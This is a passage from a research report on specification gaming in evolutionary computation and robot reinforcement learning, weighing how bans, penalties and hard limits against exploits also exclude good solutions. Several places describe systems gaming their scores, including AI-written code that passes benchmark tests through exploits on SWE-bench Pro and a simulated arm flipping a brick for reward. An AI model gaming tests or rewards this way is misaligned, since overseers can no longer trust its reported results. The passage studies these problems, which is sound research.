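Hodjat's exhaustive check is about as conclusive as a check can be, but such checks are rarely possible. A multiplexer with five address bits has $2^{37}$ possible inputs, around 137 billion, and a program that reads text or files has no practical limit on its possible inputs. Even a complete check covers only what it compares, and GenProg's scoring code had nothing to compare once the answer files were gone. Hodjat's check also ran the rules in the engine they had evolved in, so it couldn't show whether they would still work under a different order of evaluation.

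Changing the test conditions takes less work, and it exposes solutions that depend on some accident of the test. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that evolved to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too many. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping exactly at the end. Lehman and colleagues class this as a valid solution. The organism would presumably fail on a longer trail, but that matters only if it was supposed to handle longer trails.

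It is hard to know which test conditions to change. Ofria randomised the inputs to his test, and some of his programs still passed by luck. Thompson warned that no experiment could cover every combination of chip, temperature and voltage. Rajan's scripts each try a handful of new inputs. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, a newer benchmark, they helped confirm exploits on 23, but they could not determine whether the passing code was correct on another 35. The opposite error is to reject a candidate for failing under conditions it will never meet in use.

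Testing a candidate on the real system removes all of the simulator's bugs at once. Feldt's overflow would have been obvious on a real aircraft. The arm with the dead motor might not pass a hardware test so easily, because its whipping motion depends on inertia and probably friction, which a simulator can get wrong. Lehman and colleagues mention no hardware trial, so the safest claim is that the solution is valid for the simulated arm.

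Physical tests can also show that a behaviour that looks wasteful is a good solution. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and some of them spun their way there instead of steering. Spinning worked at motor speeds where the textbook method failed, was less affected by differences between robots, and was less likely to leave them stuck in corners. A penalty for turning too much would therefore have favoured the worse design.

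But a candidate can fail on hardware for reasons unrelated to any exploit, such as a wheel that slips more than the simulated one. Success on hardware is also limited evidence, since Thompson's circuit ran on a real chip from the first generation onward and still came to depend on that chip's peculiarities.

Independent experts can catch flaws that the score and every automatic check have in common. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, and scored each proposed structure by a standard criterion from geology. The scores were very high, but an expert rejected the structures outright because they were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept.

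That expert knew something about rock that the score left out, but other experts know only what past solutions have looked like. Thompson remarks that a digital designer would have found the waveforms from his half-evolved circuits absurd. When Peter Bentley proposed in the 1990s to evolve furniture, professional designers told him that computers could not invent new designs, not even for a table. His system produced several working tables, and somebody built one and used it for nearly twenty years.

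## How does a ban on an exploit come to remove good solutions?

A team can be right that a candidate is an exploit and still write a patch that removes good solutions, because the patch applies to everything the search will ever produce and the team has judged only one candidate. Some good solutions break the new rule. Others are still allowed, but the search can no longer find them, and that loss is harder to notice.

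### Features that exploits and good solutions share

Designers usually ban a visible feature of the exploit, such as a particular line of code or, with Cheney's soft robots, a small body. The ban also removes every legitimate solution that has that feature.

In drug discovery, chemists test large collections of molecules in assays, laboratory tests whose signal is supposed to show that a molecule acts on a particular protein. Some molecules produce the signal in other ways, for example through their colour or by chemically disabling the protein. Chemists call them pan-assay interference compounds, or PAINS, and *Activity artifacts in drug discovery and different facets of compound promiscuity* describes them as molecules that "fake" activity. In this report's terms, they are exploits of the assay. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* warns that molecule-designing software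 optimised only for a predicted score may also produce PAINS unless its designers penalise or remove them.

In 2010 Baell and Holloway published a list of molecular fragments that are common in these compounds, and chemists now use it to filter out any molecule that contains one. Some working medicines also contain these fragments. *Essential Medicinal Chemistry of Essential Medicines* reports 12 such drugs, 3% of the essential medicines list, and *Monitoring drug promiscuity over time* found 23, about 4.4% of the drugs it covered. Many established drugs are older than the filter, so they are a useful sample of what it would have rejected. They are still only a rough guide, because approved drugs have passed years of other tests and don't resemble the molecules in a typical screen.

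*Monitoring drug promiscuity over time* also compared how many proteins each drug seemed to act on. In loosely checked data, drugs with suspect fragments seemed to act on far more proteins than other drugs, but in the most reliable data the two groups were comparable. Better measurements may therefore remove much of the false signal without a ban on any molecule.

### Limits with a safety margin

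A search for a lighter, cheaper or faster design continues until it reaches a limit, so the best design is often right at that limit. According to *Infeasibility Driven Evolutionary Algorithm (IDEA) for Engineering Design Optimization* (2008), this is true of most design problems. A ban with a safety margin therefore removes the best solutions first.

A standard test problem, the design of a cylindrical pressure vessel, shows how much a margin can cost. Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, gives the cost of a vessel with inner radius $R$, length $L$, shell thickness $T_s$ and end-cap thickness $T_h$ as

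$$0.6224\,T_sRL + 1.7781\,T_hR^2 + 3.1661\,T_s^2L + 19.84\,T_s^2R .$$

The shell must be at least $0.0193R$ thick and the caps at least $0.00954R$. Every term in the cost grows with thickness, so the cheapest vessel has the thinnest walls allowed, rounded up to the nearest available steel plate.

Suppose a search exploits a bug in the strength calculation by making the walls far too thin, and the designers respond by requiring walls 10% thicker than a vessel needs. For any given radius and length, two of the four cost terms rise by 10% and the other two by 21%, so the best design still allowed costs between 10% and 21% more. The sound vessels that the patch bans may be a tiny share of all sound vessels, but they include the cheapest, so the share of $G$ that a patch rejects is a poor guide to the damage it does.

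The margin may still be sensible if the designers don't know exactly where sound vessels end and exploits begin. A more accurate strength calculation would let them shrink it.

### Good solutions that stay legal but out of reach

In a simple example, each candidate is a number from 0 to 10, and its score equals the number up to 9 and falls after that. The search starts at 2, changes the number by at most 1 at a time, and keeps a change only if the score improves. Without any bans, it climbs to 9.

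Now suppose an exploit turns up somewhere between 4 and 6, and the designers ban that whole range. The best solution, which scores 9, is still legal. But the search climbs to just under 4 and stops there, because it can move at most 1 per step and crossing the banned range would take a step of more than 2. The designers end up with a score of about 4.

The candidates between 4 and 6 are stepping stones, which the search passes through to reach a better candidate. Counting the false rejections, $P_t \cap G$, would miss most of this loss, because 9 is not among them. The loss depends on the search as much as on the ban, since the search would still reach 9 if it started at 7 or could take steps of 3.

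A ban on harmful changes can also block the way to good solutions. Ofria deleted mutants that copied faster, whereas *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) describes a ban on mutations that made digital organisms worse. The restricted populations ended up less fit than the unrestricted ones, because some harmful mutations in the unrestricted populations combined with later mutations to produce improvements that the organisms could not otherwise reach.

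### Small losses that add up

A patch that rejects 2% of legitimate solutions looks harmless. If designers add 20 such patches and each rejects its 2% independently of the others, the share of legitimate solutions left is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67 .$$

If each patch independently rejects 2% of legitimate solutions, about half are gone after 35 patches. The loss depends heavily on how much the rejections overlap. After 20 patches, 98% of legitimate solutions survive if every patch rejects the same ones, but only 60% survive if no two patches reject the same solution. Testing each patch separately can't show how much they overlap.

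Chemical filters have piled up in this way. *CustomKinFragLib*, a tool for trimming a library of molecular fragments, combines 480 PAINS structures with a second list of 105, and notes that the two may overlap. *The ChEMBL database in 2017* describes applying eight sets of filters to a large public collection of molecules, but warns against using them as a blanket filter because about half of approved drugs trigger at least one alert. Eight independent filters that each caught 3% of drugs would together catch only 22%, so some of the others must be much stricter than the PAINS list.

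Test suites for AI-written code also tend to grow one patch at a time. After repairing a simulator or verifier, a team could check whether any earlier bans are now unnecessary and drop them.

### What to do with candidates that break a rule

The large literature on constrained search in evolutionary computing mostly covers rules that were part of the problem from the start, such as the minimum wall thickness of a vessel. In this literature, a candidate is feasible if it obeys every rule and infeasible otherwise. Infeasible candidates can be very common. If each of $n$ variables independently breaks its limit with probability $p$, a candidate breaks at least one limit with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. *The importance of being constrained* (2022) cites experiments in which up to 93% of the candidates that highly competitive algorithms produced on harder problems were infeasible, and asks whether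 the algorithm or the rule enforcement determines where the search goes.

The simplest approach, which researchers call the death penalty, is to discard every candidate that breaks a rule. This saves computation because the computer doesn't have to evaluate those candidates, but the search gets no information from them. If the first generation contains no feasible candidates, they all score zero and selection can't favor any of them over the others.

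The usual penalty grows with how badly a candidate breaks each rule:

$$\text{penalised score} = f(x) - \sum_i r_i\,v_i(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the ordinary score, $v_i(x)$ measures how badly candidate $x$ breaks rule $i$, and $r_i$ sets the severity. In the number example, let $v$ be the distance to the nearest allowed number, which is never more than 1. If $r$ is below 1, the penalised score keeps rising through the banned range and the search climbs across to 9. If $r$ is above 1, the score falls as soon as the search enters the range, so it stops near 4 just as it does under a ban.

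Coello Coello describes a rule of thumb that the penalty should be just high enough that no solution violating the constraint scores best. This is difficult to follow because designers often don't know where the boundary lies. Some algorithms raise the penalty during the run or adjust it according to whether the best candidates are feasible, and reinforcement learning also has adjustable penalties.

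Repair changes a violator into a nearby feasible candidate. The algorithm can put the repaired version into the population, or keep the original and give it the repaired version's score. Keeping the original helps in the number example. A step from 3.9 to 4.8 gets the score of the nearest allowed number, just under 4, which is slightly better. The next step can go from 4.8 to 5.7, whose nearest allowed number is just over 6, so the search has crossed the banned range. Replacing 4.8 with its repaired version would put the search back to just under 4. Coello Coello reports two rules of thumb for the share of repaired candidates that should replace their originals: 5% for problems such as route planning, where the parts of a solution have to be chosen or ordered, and 15% for numerical problems with nonlinear constraints.

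Feasibility ranking needs no penalty. In Kalyanmoy Deb's version, a feasible candidate beats any infeasible one, the better score wins between two feasible candidates, and the smaller violation wins between two infeasible ones. The search can therefore move toward feasible solutions even when the whole first generation breaks the rules. But once there are feasible candidates, infeasible ones always lose to them, so the search would get stuck near 4 almost as surely as it would under a ban.

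Many later methods relax that preference. Singh, Isaacs and colleagues (2009), in *Performance of infeasibility driven evolutionary algorithm (IDEA)*, point out that a search that always prefers feasible candidates approaches the boundary from only one side, and their algorithm deliberately keeps a fraction of infeasible ones. *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (2022) describes a "push and pull" search that first ignores the constraints and then draws the population back towards feasibility. *RDEx-CSOP* (2026) sets a tolerance based on how badly its current best candidates violate the constraints, then tightens it during the run and holds it at zero for the last fifth of the evaluations. In the number example, any early tolerance above 0.5 is enough, because it leaves a gap of less than 1 to jump.

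Patching an exploit is harder than enforcing an ordinary constraint because the exploit's score is inflated. A vessel with walls that are too thin breaks a rule, but it really is cheap, so its score is accurate. Suppose an exploit at 5 scores 12 and the best real solution scores 9. A penalty mild enough to let the search through the range takes off less than 1 point, which leaves the exploit well ahead. Bringing it below 9 takes a deduction of more than 3 points, which is severe enough to keep the search out of the range entirely. Tolerating the exploit temporarily is also risky, because the population may crowd around it and have nowhere to go when the tolerance ends.

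Repair avoids this problem if the original solution stays in the search but takes the repaired version's score. The exploit at 5 then scores about 4 or 6 instead of 12, and the search can still pass through it. But someone has to know how to repair a violator. It is easy to enlarge a robot that is too small, but there is no obvious way to turn a program that cheats on its tests into a similar one that doesn't.

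### Does keeping violators find better solutions?

*Genetic Algorithms, Numerical Optimization, and Constraints* (Michalewicz, 1995) compared six methods on five numerical problems, with ten runs of each method. One problem was to minimize a number under six constraints. Only about ten in a million random candidates satisfied all six, and the best solution that did, with a value of 7,049, lay at the limit of every constraint.

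One method kept every candidate within the three simplest, linear rules and penalised violations of the others more heavily as the run went on. Its best result was 7,378 and its median was 8,206. Discarding every candidate that broke a rule did worse, with a best result of 7,873 and a median of 8,559, even though Michalewicz had given those runs a feasible starting population. From a random start, discarding rule-breaking candidates produced nothing useful on this problem.

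The penalty method's advantage was modest and inconsistent. Its worst run, at 9,653, was worse than the worst run with discarding, at 8,669. The methods also started differently, so the treatment of violators may not explain the whole gap. Two other penalty methods did much worse. Their median answers, 2,450 and 4,213, look far better than the true optimum because they broke three of the rules. The penalties were too small to outweigh what the search gained by breaking the rules.

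Michalewicz also found that a strict method, which ranked every feasible candidate above every infeasible one, gave the best results of any method on another of the problems when it started from a feasible population. In *A Survey of Constraint Handling Techniques in Evolutionary Computation Methods*, Michalewicz notes that with such a start, selection removes nearly all infeasible candidates anyway. The same survey argues that a search can often reach the optimum more easily if it can "cross" an infeasible region, especially when the feasible region has an irregular shape.

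Coello Coello later compared discarding with four kinds of penalty, all using the same basic evolutionary algorithm. Another method kept the score and the rule violations separate instead of combining them into one number. The table gives average results, and lower is better.

| Problem | Discard violators | Range of the four penalties | Score and violations kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himmelblau's function | −30,429 | −30,540 to −30,442 | −30,863 |
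| Welded beam | 3.12 | 2.95 to 3.16 | 1.92 |
| Pressure vessel | 6,617 | 6,656 to 6,692 | 6,264 |

On Himmelblau's function, a standard test problem with five variables, all four penalties beat discarding. The best did so by about two standard errors over 30 runs, which is only suggestive. On the pressure vessel, discarding beat all four, but by less than the typical variation between runs. The separate treatment clearly won on all three problems, but it used a different evolutionary algorithm, so the table can't show how much of its advantage came from the way it handled violators.

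After thirty years of work, no constraint-handling method is best for every problem. Michalewicz and Schoenauer (1996), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Constrained Parameter Optimization Problems*, called the results on many test cases disappointing. *Ranking Constraints via Topological Dual-Directional Search in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) reports that early methods, including strict feasibility ranking, often performed poorly on highly complex problems but remain the foundation of modern ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Component Auto-Configuration of Differential Evolution Algorithm for Constrained Optimization* (2025) describes a system that chooses among seven techniques, which still include the death penalty.

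### When a ban does no harm

A ban can also make a search better. Suppose a share $g$ of all candidates is good enough, and the search picks candidates at random, so it needs $1/g$ tries on average. A ban removes a share $b$ of all candidates and a share $c$ of the good ones. If the search now generates only legal candidates, the average number of tries becomes

$$\frac{1-b}{(1-c)\,g} .$$

If a search tries candidates at random, a ban that removes half of all candidates but only 2% of the good solutions cuts the expected number of tries needed to find a good one by almost half. Real searches aren't random, and a ban may remove an intermediate candidate that would have led to a good solution, but the calculation shows why some false rejections can be worth accepting.

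GENOCOP, a system Michalewicz developed, gets this benefit by building some of the rules into the search. If two variables must add up to 10, it searches over only one of them, because the other follows. It then combines feasible candidates so that their offspring are always feasible. This works when the rules are linear, but few bans on exploits are linear.

Strictness also seems to help in a recent system that evolves written instructions for a language model. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) uses the system to sort computer security alerts into those that need a human analyst and those that an agent can close. The final instructions must not miss any real threat among 100 past alerts, and if none qualify, people handle the alerts. During the search, the system tries new instructions on batches of five alerts and drops any that miss a threat before running a full test. Without this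 check and the repeated rounds of revision that accompany it, only one run in three produced usable instructions, compared with all three for the full system. The experiment removed both together, so it doesn't show how much the check contributed.

However, instructions that pass their batch but miss a threat in the full test can stay in REFINE's pool as parents for later versions. Chen and colleagues argue that a single edit can suddenly change which threats the agent misses, so a strict ranking would discard accurate instructions that are one edit from being safe. This is the stepping-stone argument again, but they did not test it by running the system without those parents.

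A ban can remove half of all good solutions without lowering the best possible score. Suppose the designers of a symmetrical walking robot forbid every gait that starts with the left leg. Each forbidden gait has a mirror image that starts with the right leg and scores the same. As long as the search can reach the right-legged versions, the designers lose only variety, which they may need later if the robot's right leg breaks.

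### Measuring the damage

To find out whether a ban is harmful, designers need to run the search with and without it and compare the best score the search can reach, the variety of working solutions it finds, and the time it takes. They can measure variety with an algorithm such as MAP-Elites, which Cully's team used on the six-legged robot, by counting the categories that contain a working candidate. They can measure time by counting how many candidates the search tests before it reaches a given score. Both versions need the same amount of computing. Each also needs several runs, since the results of Michalewicz's ten runs per method overlapped considerably between methods.

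A search without the ban may return the exploit, so a fair comparison requires either stopping the exploit in some other way, such as repairing the simulator, or having people inspect the results and throw the exploits out. Inspection works only if the exploit hasn't taken over the whole population.

If a search does worse with the ban, designers can start it from a good solution found without the ban. If that solution breaks the rule, the ban rejects it directly. If the solution is legal and keeps its high score, but the search never finds it from the usual start, the ban has probably removed the intermediate solutions that led to it. A different start or larger search steps may then recover it without changing the rule.

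## What do hard limits on movement cost a learning robot?

Researchers who train robots by reinforcement learning patch exploits much as Sims and Krcah did. They have also run more comparisons with and without a given rule, which show what the robot loses because of it.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. The arm learned nothing when they rewarded only the finished stack, because random movements almost never stack two bricks, so they added smaller rewards for steps along the way. The reward for grasping and lifting the brick depended on the height of its underside, according to Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*. In a well-known exploit, the arm earned this reward by flipping the brick so that its underside faced up, without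 lifting it.

Popov and colleagues attribute the problem to using the "wrong reference point" on the brick, but they don't explain the fix in detail. In their published reward, the arm earns 0.25 once the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, which they say is possible only if the arm is holding the brick. A finished stack earns 1. Krakovna and colleagues suggest describing the goal more fully by also requiring the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

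Both versions describe where the brick should end up. The designers could instead have ended the attempt whenever the brick tilted too far. That would also prevent the flip, but it would rule out solutions in which the arm tilts the brick while carrying it and straightens it before stacking.

### How the rules pile up

Designers write far more rules for walking robots than for brick-stacking arms. A robot rewarded only for speed may drag its feet, slide along on its shins or shake its joints in a way that would wreck real motors. Designers usually correct each fault by adding a term to the reward. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) counted between 6 and 14 terms in five earlier walking controllers, and they write that balancing the terms often takes months.

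They also describe a small patch-and-rerun cycle. A simulated robot earned reward for moving forward at more than 1 m/s with little torque, the turning force at its joints. But it touched the ground with parts other than its feet, its feet slipped, and it didn't trot (move its diagonal legs together). The engineer tried penalty weights of 1, 100 and 10,000 before the body contact stopped. For slipping, a weight of 100 was too weak and 10,000 cut the speed reward from 0.96 to 0.78, so the engineer settled on 1,000. Two more rounds produced a trot, but slipping had risen again, from 0.09 to 0.12 m/s.

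That took nine rounds with penalties and three with explicit limits, which also ended with a slightly higher speed reward (0.92 against 0.87). Kim and colleagues chose this scenario to show the advantages of their method, and an engineer who guessed better weights would have needed fewer rounds. The trot was also only a preference, so a robot that moved well with another gait would have failed that rule.

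Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026) give a recent example of such a list in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*. They used the same reward to train a four-legged and a two-legged robot to reach a goal across difficult ground.

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Being at the goal in the last four seconds | 100 |
| Facing the right way in the last two seconds | 50 |
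| Moving towards the goal | 5 |
| Standing still at the goal | 5 |
| Triggering an early end to the attempt | −10, once |
| Each undesired event | −1 |
| Rolling the body from side to side | −0.1 |
| Abrupt changes between commands | −0.01 |
| Joint speed, torque and acceleration | −0.001 |
| Acceleration of body parts | −0.001 |
| Contact forces above the robot's weight | −0.00001 |
| Joint angles close to their limits | −1,000 |
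| Joint speeds close to their limits | −1 |
| Joint torques close to their limits | −1 |

The weights are not directly comparable because the terms have different units. The "undesired events" include spinning too fast, leaping on flat ground, stumbling, slipping, self-collision, and touching anything with a part other than a foot. The last three terms are there because the simulation can become unrealistic when joints near their limits.

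All the weights except the −10 apply per second. The robot therefore loses about 1 point for resting a knee on a ledge for one second, while being at the goal at the end earns it up to 100. It can still score higher by using its knees when they help it reach the goal.

### Three ways to impose a limit

A designer who wants a hard limit rather than a penalty can have the simulator check the limit at every step and end the episode, which is one training attempt, when the robot breaks the limit. The robot then loses whatever reward it could still have earned, so the learning algorithm comes to favour policies that stay within the limit. This works only if continuing would earn the robot more reward. If the robot loses points at every step, stopping early raises its score, and the rule may teach it to fall over quickly.

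Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, softened this method. CaT stands for "constraints as terminations". At each step the algorithm computes

$$\delta_t = \max_i \; p_i \cdot \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\max(0,\,c_i)}{c_i^{\max}}\right),$$

where $c_i$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations, and $p_i$ is a cap that the designer chooses. The algorithm then multiplies the reward from this step and all later ones by $1-\delta_t$. A small violation costs a little future reward and a large one costs more. With $p_i = 1$ the largest violations wipe out the future, as in an ordinary termination. The simulation itself carries on, so a robot that broke a limit can still learn to get back within it.

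Constrained optimisation gives each limit a budget. Reinforcement learning normally treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 that makes later rewards count less. A constrained Markov decision process adds cost functions $C_1,\dots,C_K$ and a budget $d_k$ for each. The problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

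$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t C_{k,t}\right] \le d_k \;\text{ for every } k ,$$

where $C_{k,t}$ is the cost that function $C_k$ assigns to step $t$.

For body contact, Kim and colleagues set the cost to 1 on any time step when something other than a foot touches the ground and 0 otherwise, and allowed an average of 0.025 per time step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this limits the total discounted cost to $0.025/(1-0.99) = 2.5$. The limit applies to the expected cost, so a policy may exceed it in some episodes if it stays below the limit in others.

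To enforce the budgets, their algorithm adds to the objective a term that falls steeply as the policy nears a limit. An untrained policy breaks many limits at once, so the algorithm starts with looser budgets, just above the policy's current levels, and tightens them as the policy improves. Other algorithms use Lagrange multipliers, which act as self-adjusting penalties.

A shield instead checks each action the policy proposes and, if the action would break a limit, substitutes a safe one before the robot moves. This is most useful when the robot learns in the real world, where even one violation during training can break something. The shield needs a reliable way to predict violations and a safe action to fall back on. The robot also never finds out what the forbidden action would have led to. CaT keeps that information but doesn't protect a real robot in the same way, because it only makes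 violations rarer during training and nothing blocks them afterwards.

The practical differences are still disputed. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) says that constrained optimisation needs a separate value function, a learned predictor of future cost, for each limit, and becomes unstable as more limits are added. But Kim and colleagues had already used one network to predict every cost, with about a tenth of the parameters that separate networks needed.

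Ending episodes early also makes violations harder to measure, because a robot that falls after one second has only one second to break other rules. *LOCU* (2026) avoids this by keeping the episode running after a fall, with the robot's state and reward frozen until the episode's time is up.

### Which limits cost something?

Enforcing every limit strictly can prevent a robot from learning. Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, under more than 60 limits. When they set $p_i = 1$ for every limit, the robot earned no reward. They suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it never receives a useful signal. When they kept $p_i = 1$ only for foot impacts and for contact with the knees or trunk, and raised $p_i$ for the other limits from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, the robot earned a reward of 683 and exceeded its torque limit only 0.5% of the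 time.

They then tested style rules on the real robot. The rules kept the body within about 6 degrees of level, limited the hip angles, and set how long each foot stayed in the air and how many feet touched the ground. One version always applied the rules, and another dropped them on rough ground. Each version had four separately trained policies, and each policy attempted every obstacle ten times.

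| Obstacle | Style rules always on | Style rules off on rough ground |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 50% | 100% |
| Stairs, sideways | 40% | 42.5% |
| Slope | 30% | 97.5% |
| Platform | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| Average | 34.4% | 79.4% |

The robot had to tilt to climb the platform, which was about as high as its body, but the rule about staying level discouraged tilting. The extra rules didn't protect the motors, either. With them always on, the robot exceeded its torque limit 3.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% when they were turned off on rough ground.

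In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of limit more carefully. They trained a simulated Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, with different combinations of hardware limits, gait rules and a penalty for energy use. The hardware limits covered torque, joint speed and acceleration, abrupt commands and body tilt. The gait rules covered time in the air and the number of feet on the ground. In the table, terrain level is the difficulty the robot reached in training, and cost of transport is the energy it used divided by its weight times the distance it travelled. The last column gives the share of time spent over the limit, for the joint and limit with the highest share.

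| Training | Terrain level | Cost of transport | Time over limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware limits | 3.72 | 1.18 | 0.86% |
| Hardware limits and gait rules | 3.33 | 0.94 | 0.66% |
| Hardware limits and energy charge | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.50% |
| Hardware limits, energy charge and gait rules | 2.65 | 0.43 | 0.9% |
| Hardware limits as penalties, and energy charge | 3.01 | 0.34 | 1.9% |
| Energy charge, no hardware limits | 2.5 | 1.53 | 53.4% |

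The gait rules lowered the terrain level with or without the energy charge. They saved some energy without the charge, but with it they raised the cost of transport by about half, because the robot kept bounding instead of switching to a more efficient trot. The hardware limits raised the terrain level, even though the robot exploited inaccuracies in the simulator when they were removed. Each result except the one for penalties comes from 12 training runs, and the differences in terrain level are well outside the margins of error. The penalty version had only three runs at the best of three weights, so better tuning might close some of that gap.

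When the team switched the gait rules off on rough ground, the Go2 reached a terrain level of 3.23, no better than with the rules always on. This doesn't match the tests on Solo-12. The limit on body tilt may explain part of the difference. The Solo-12 tests treated it as a style rule and switched it off on rough ground, whereas the Go2 experiments treated it as a hardware limit and left it on.

A robot trained under many limits can follow commands about as well as one trained without them. Kim and colleagues imposed 11 constraints on a robot called Raibo, including a required trotting gait and a ban on body contact. With the same form of speed reward, its error in following speed commands averaged 0.367, against 0.359 for a controller trained with twelve reward terms and no constraints. But Raibo followed commands less well when the team changed the algorithm so that it began penalising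 policies further from each limit. Its joints were then outside their allowed angles 0.4% of the time instead of 1.5%, though the constraint permitted 2.5%.

A foot-clearance rule that is sensible for one robot can be wrong for another. The same team required the Unitree Go1 to lift its feet at least 5 cm on average, a reasonable precaution because their robots could not see the ground. Kordos and colleagues' Go2 had a map of the terrain and no clearance rule. Under hardware limits and the energy penalty, it lifted its feet 2.3 cm on flat ground and 5.7 cm on rough ground. A 5 cm minimum would have made it waste energy on flat ground.

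### What happens if the knees may never touch the ground?

Ending the episode when a knee or the trunk touches the ground is an easy and common way to stop a robot from crawling when it should walk. *CMP* (2026), which trains a legged robot that has an arm, ends the episode if the trunk, hips, thighs, head or any part of the arm touches something with a force above 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple.

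Suppose a fallen robot needs to kneel for one second to get up, and could then walk for the rest of a ten-second episode. Under a strict termination rule, it loses all further reward as soon as its knee touches the ground, so kneeling and then standing up earns no more than staying on its knees. The reward therefore doesn't steer the learning algorithm toward the motion that leads to recovery.

A softer termination may not help much. Solo-12's controller makes 50 decisions a second. If the robot kneels for one second and each step counts as a full violation with $p_i = 0.25$, the reward for everything after it gets up shrinks to $0.75^{50}$ of its value, less than a millionth. With $p_i = 0.05$, about 8% is left. CaT's soft limits therefore reduce later reward much less after a brief stumble than after a second of kneeling.

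A budget of 2.5% allows an average of a quarter of a second of contact in a ten-second episode. A robot that needed to kneel for one second in every episode would exceed it. If the robot fell and knelt in only one episode in five, contact would average 0.2 seconds and stay within the budget (ignoring the discount factor). Whether the robot can learn to get up depends partly on how often training makes it fall.

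Getting up requires these contacts. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) points out that a fallen humanoid may have to push against the ground with parts other than its feet, and that its torso must first tilt down for several seconds. A rule against low or tilted bodies would penalise that stage even if it allowed the contact. Such rules would also penalise bracing for a fall. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) describes earlier controllers that bend the knees and extend the arms to soften a fall, and trains a robot to protect its sensitive parts without prescribing which parts should land first.

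*Locomotion Beyond Feet* (2026) reports that a miniature humanoid used its hands, knees and elbows to cross knee-high walls and platforms, although some wall climbs that worked in simulation failed on the real robot. The four-legged ANYmal-D, trained with the reward in the earlier table, used its knees to climb obstacles up to 1 metre high and to recover when stepping stones tilted under it. But Zhang and colleagues still ended a training episode when the robot turned over, which would have ruled out anything like the upside-down elbow walk.

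This is evidence that knees are useful, but it doesn't show how much performance a robot loses under a ban on knee contact. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chane-Sane and colleagues trained the same robot with and without such a ban. Solo-12 climbed its platform in 77.5% of attempts after training with a strict ban, so a robot can still climb under one. The loss is probably greater for taller obstacles and for getting up.

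### Limits that belong to the task

Many roboticists would reply that these bans protect the robot. Solo-12's motors should not apply more than 3 newton-metres of torque, and its designers banned knee and trunk collisions because such impacts might destroy the robot. A gait that burns out a motor is not a legitimate solution, so excluding it is not a false rejection. The same goes for a speed limit on an arm that works beside people.

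The reply is convincing for torque but weaker for knee contact, which is a stand-in for damage. Zhang and colleagues concede that knee contact may stress robots designed to touch the ground only with their feet. Their rules mostly limit force instead of contact. The trunk may touch an obstacle, but the episode ends if the force exceeds the robot's weight. It also ends if a thigh accelerates too sharply on landing, with thresholds they took from studies of dogs and people. ANYmal-D learned to lower itself gently onto a knee when climbing down, which a ban on knee contact would have prevented.

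Some contacts are harmful even when the robot succeeds. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) therefore counts recoveries with unsafe upper-body contact separately from clean ones. Recording both helps designers see which harmful contacts a ban would prevent and which recoveries it would rule out.

### Charging for energy instead of choosing a gait

Gait rules are harder to defend as protection, and a charge for energy can often replace them. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a four-legged Unitree A1 with the reward

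$$r = -20\,|v_x - v^*| - v_y^2 - \omega^2 - 0.04\,\boldsymbol{\tau}^{\top}\dot{\boldsymbol{q}} + 20\,v^* ,$$

where $v^*$ is the target speed, $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the forward and sideways speeds, and $\omega$ is the rate of turning. The product of the joint torques $\boldsymbol{\tau}$ and joint speeds $\dot{\boldsymbol{q}}$ is mechanical power, and the last term rewards the robot for staying up. Nothing in the formula mentions feet, timing or gait.

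They trained a separate policy for each of three speeds. The robot walked at 0.375 m/s, trotted at 0.9 m/s and used a bouncing gait at 1.5 m/s, and the same gaits appeared on the real robot. In simulation, the learned policies used 65%, 47% and 3% less energy per metre at these speeds than a conventional controller with the same gaits programmed in. The conventional controller didn't optimise its leg swings for energy, so some of the saving doesn't come from the choice of gait.

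Gaits don't always emerge this easily. A single policy trained for all speeds in the obvious way learned only to walk and trot, so the team had to combine separately trained policies to get all three gaits. The Go2 robot trotted at every speed.

The energy penalty cut the Go2's cost of transport by 76% but also lowered its terrain level from 3.72 to 3.11, because high steps use energy. A robot that could not see the terrain lost much more, reaching only level 1.4 and feeling its way forward with one leg. On a real course of two platforms and a ramp, though, Kordos and colleagues recorded four successes in five attempts with the penalty and none without it. The robot trained without the penalty spent about a quarter of its time with all four feet off the ground, which left it little room for errors in timing.

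## How many valid programs are rejected when graders of AI-written code are tightened?

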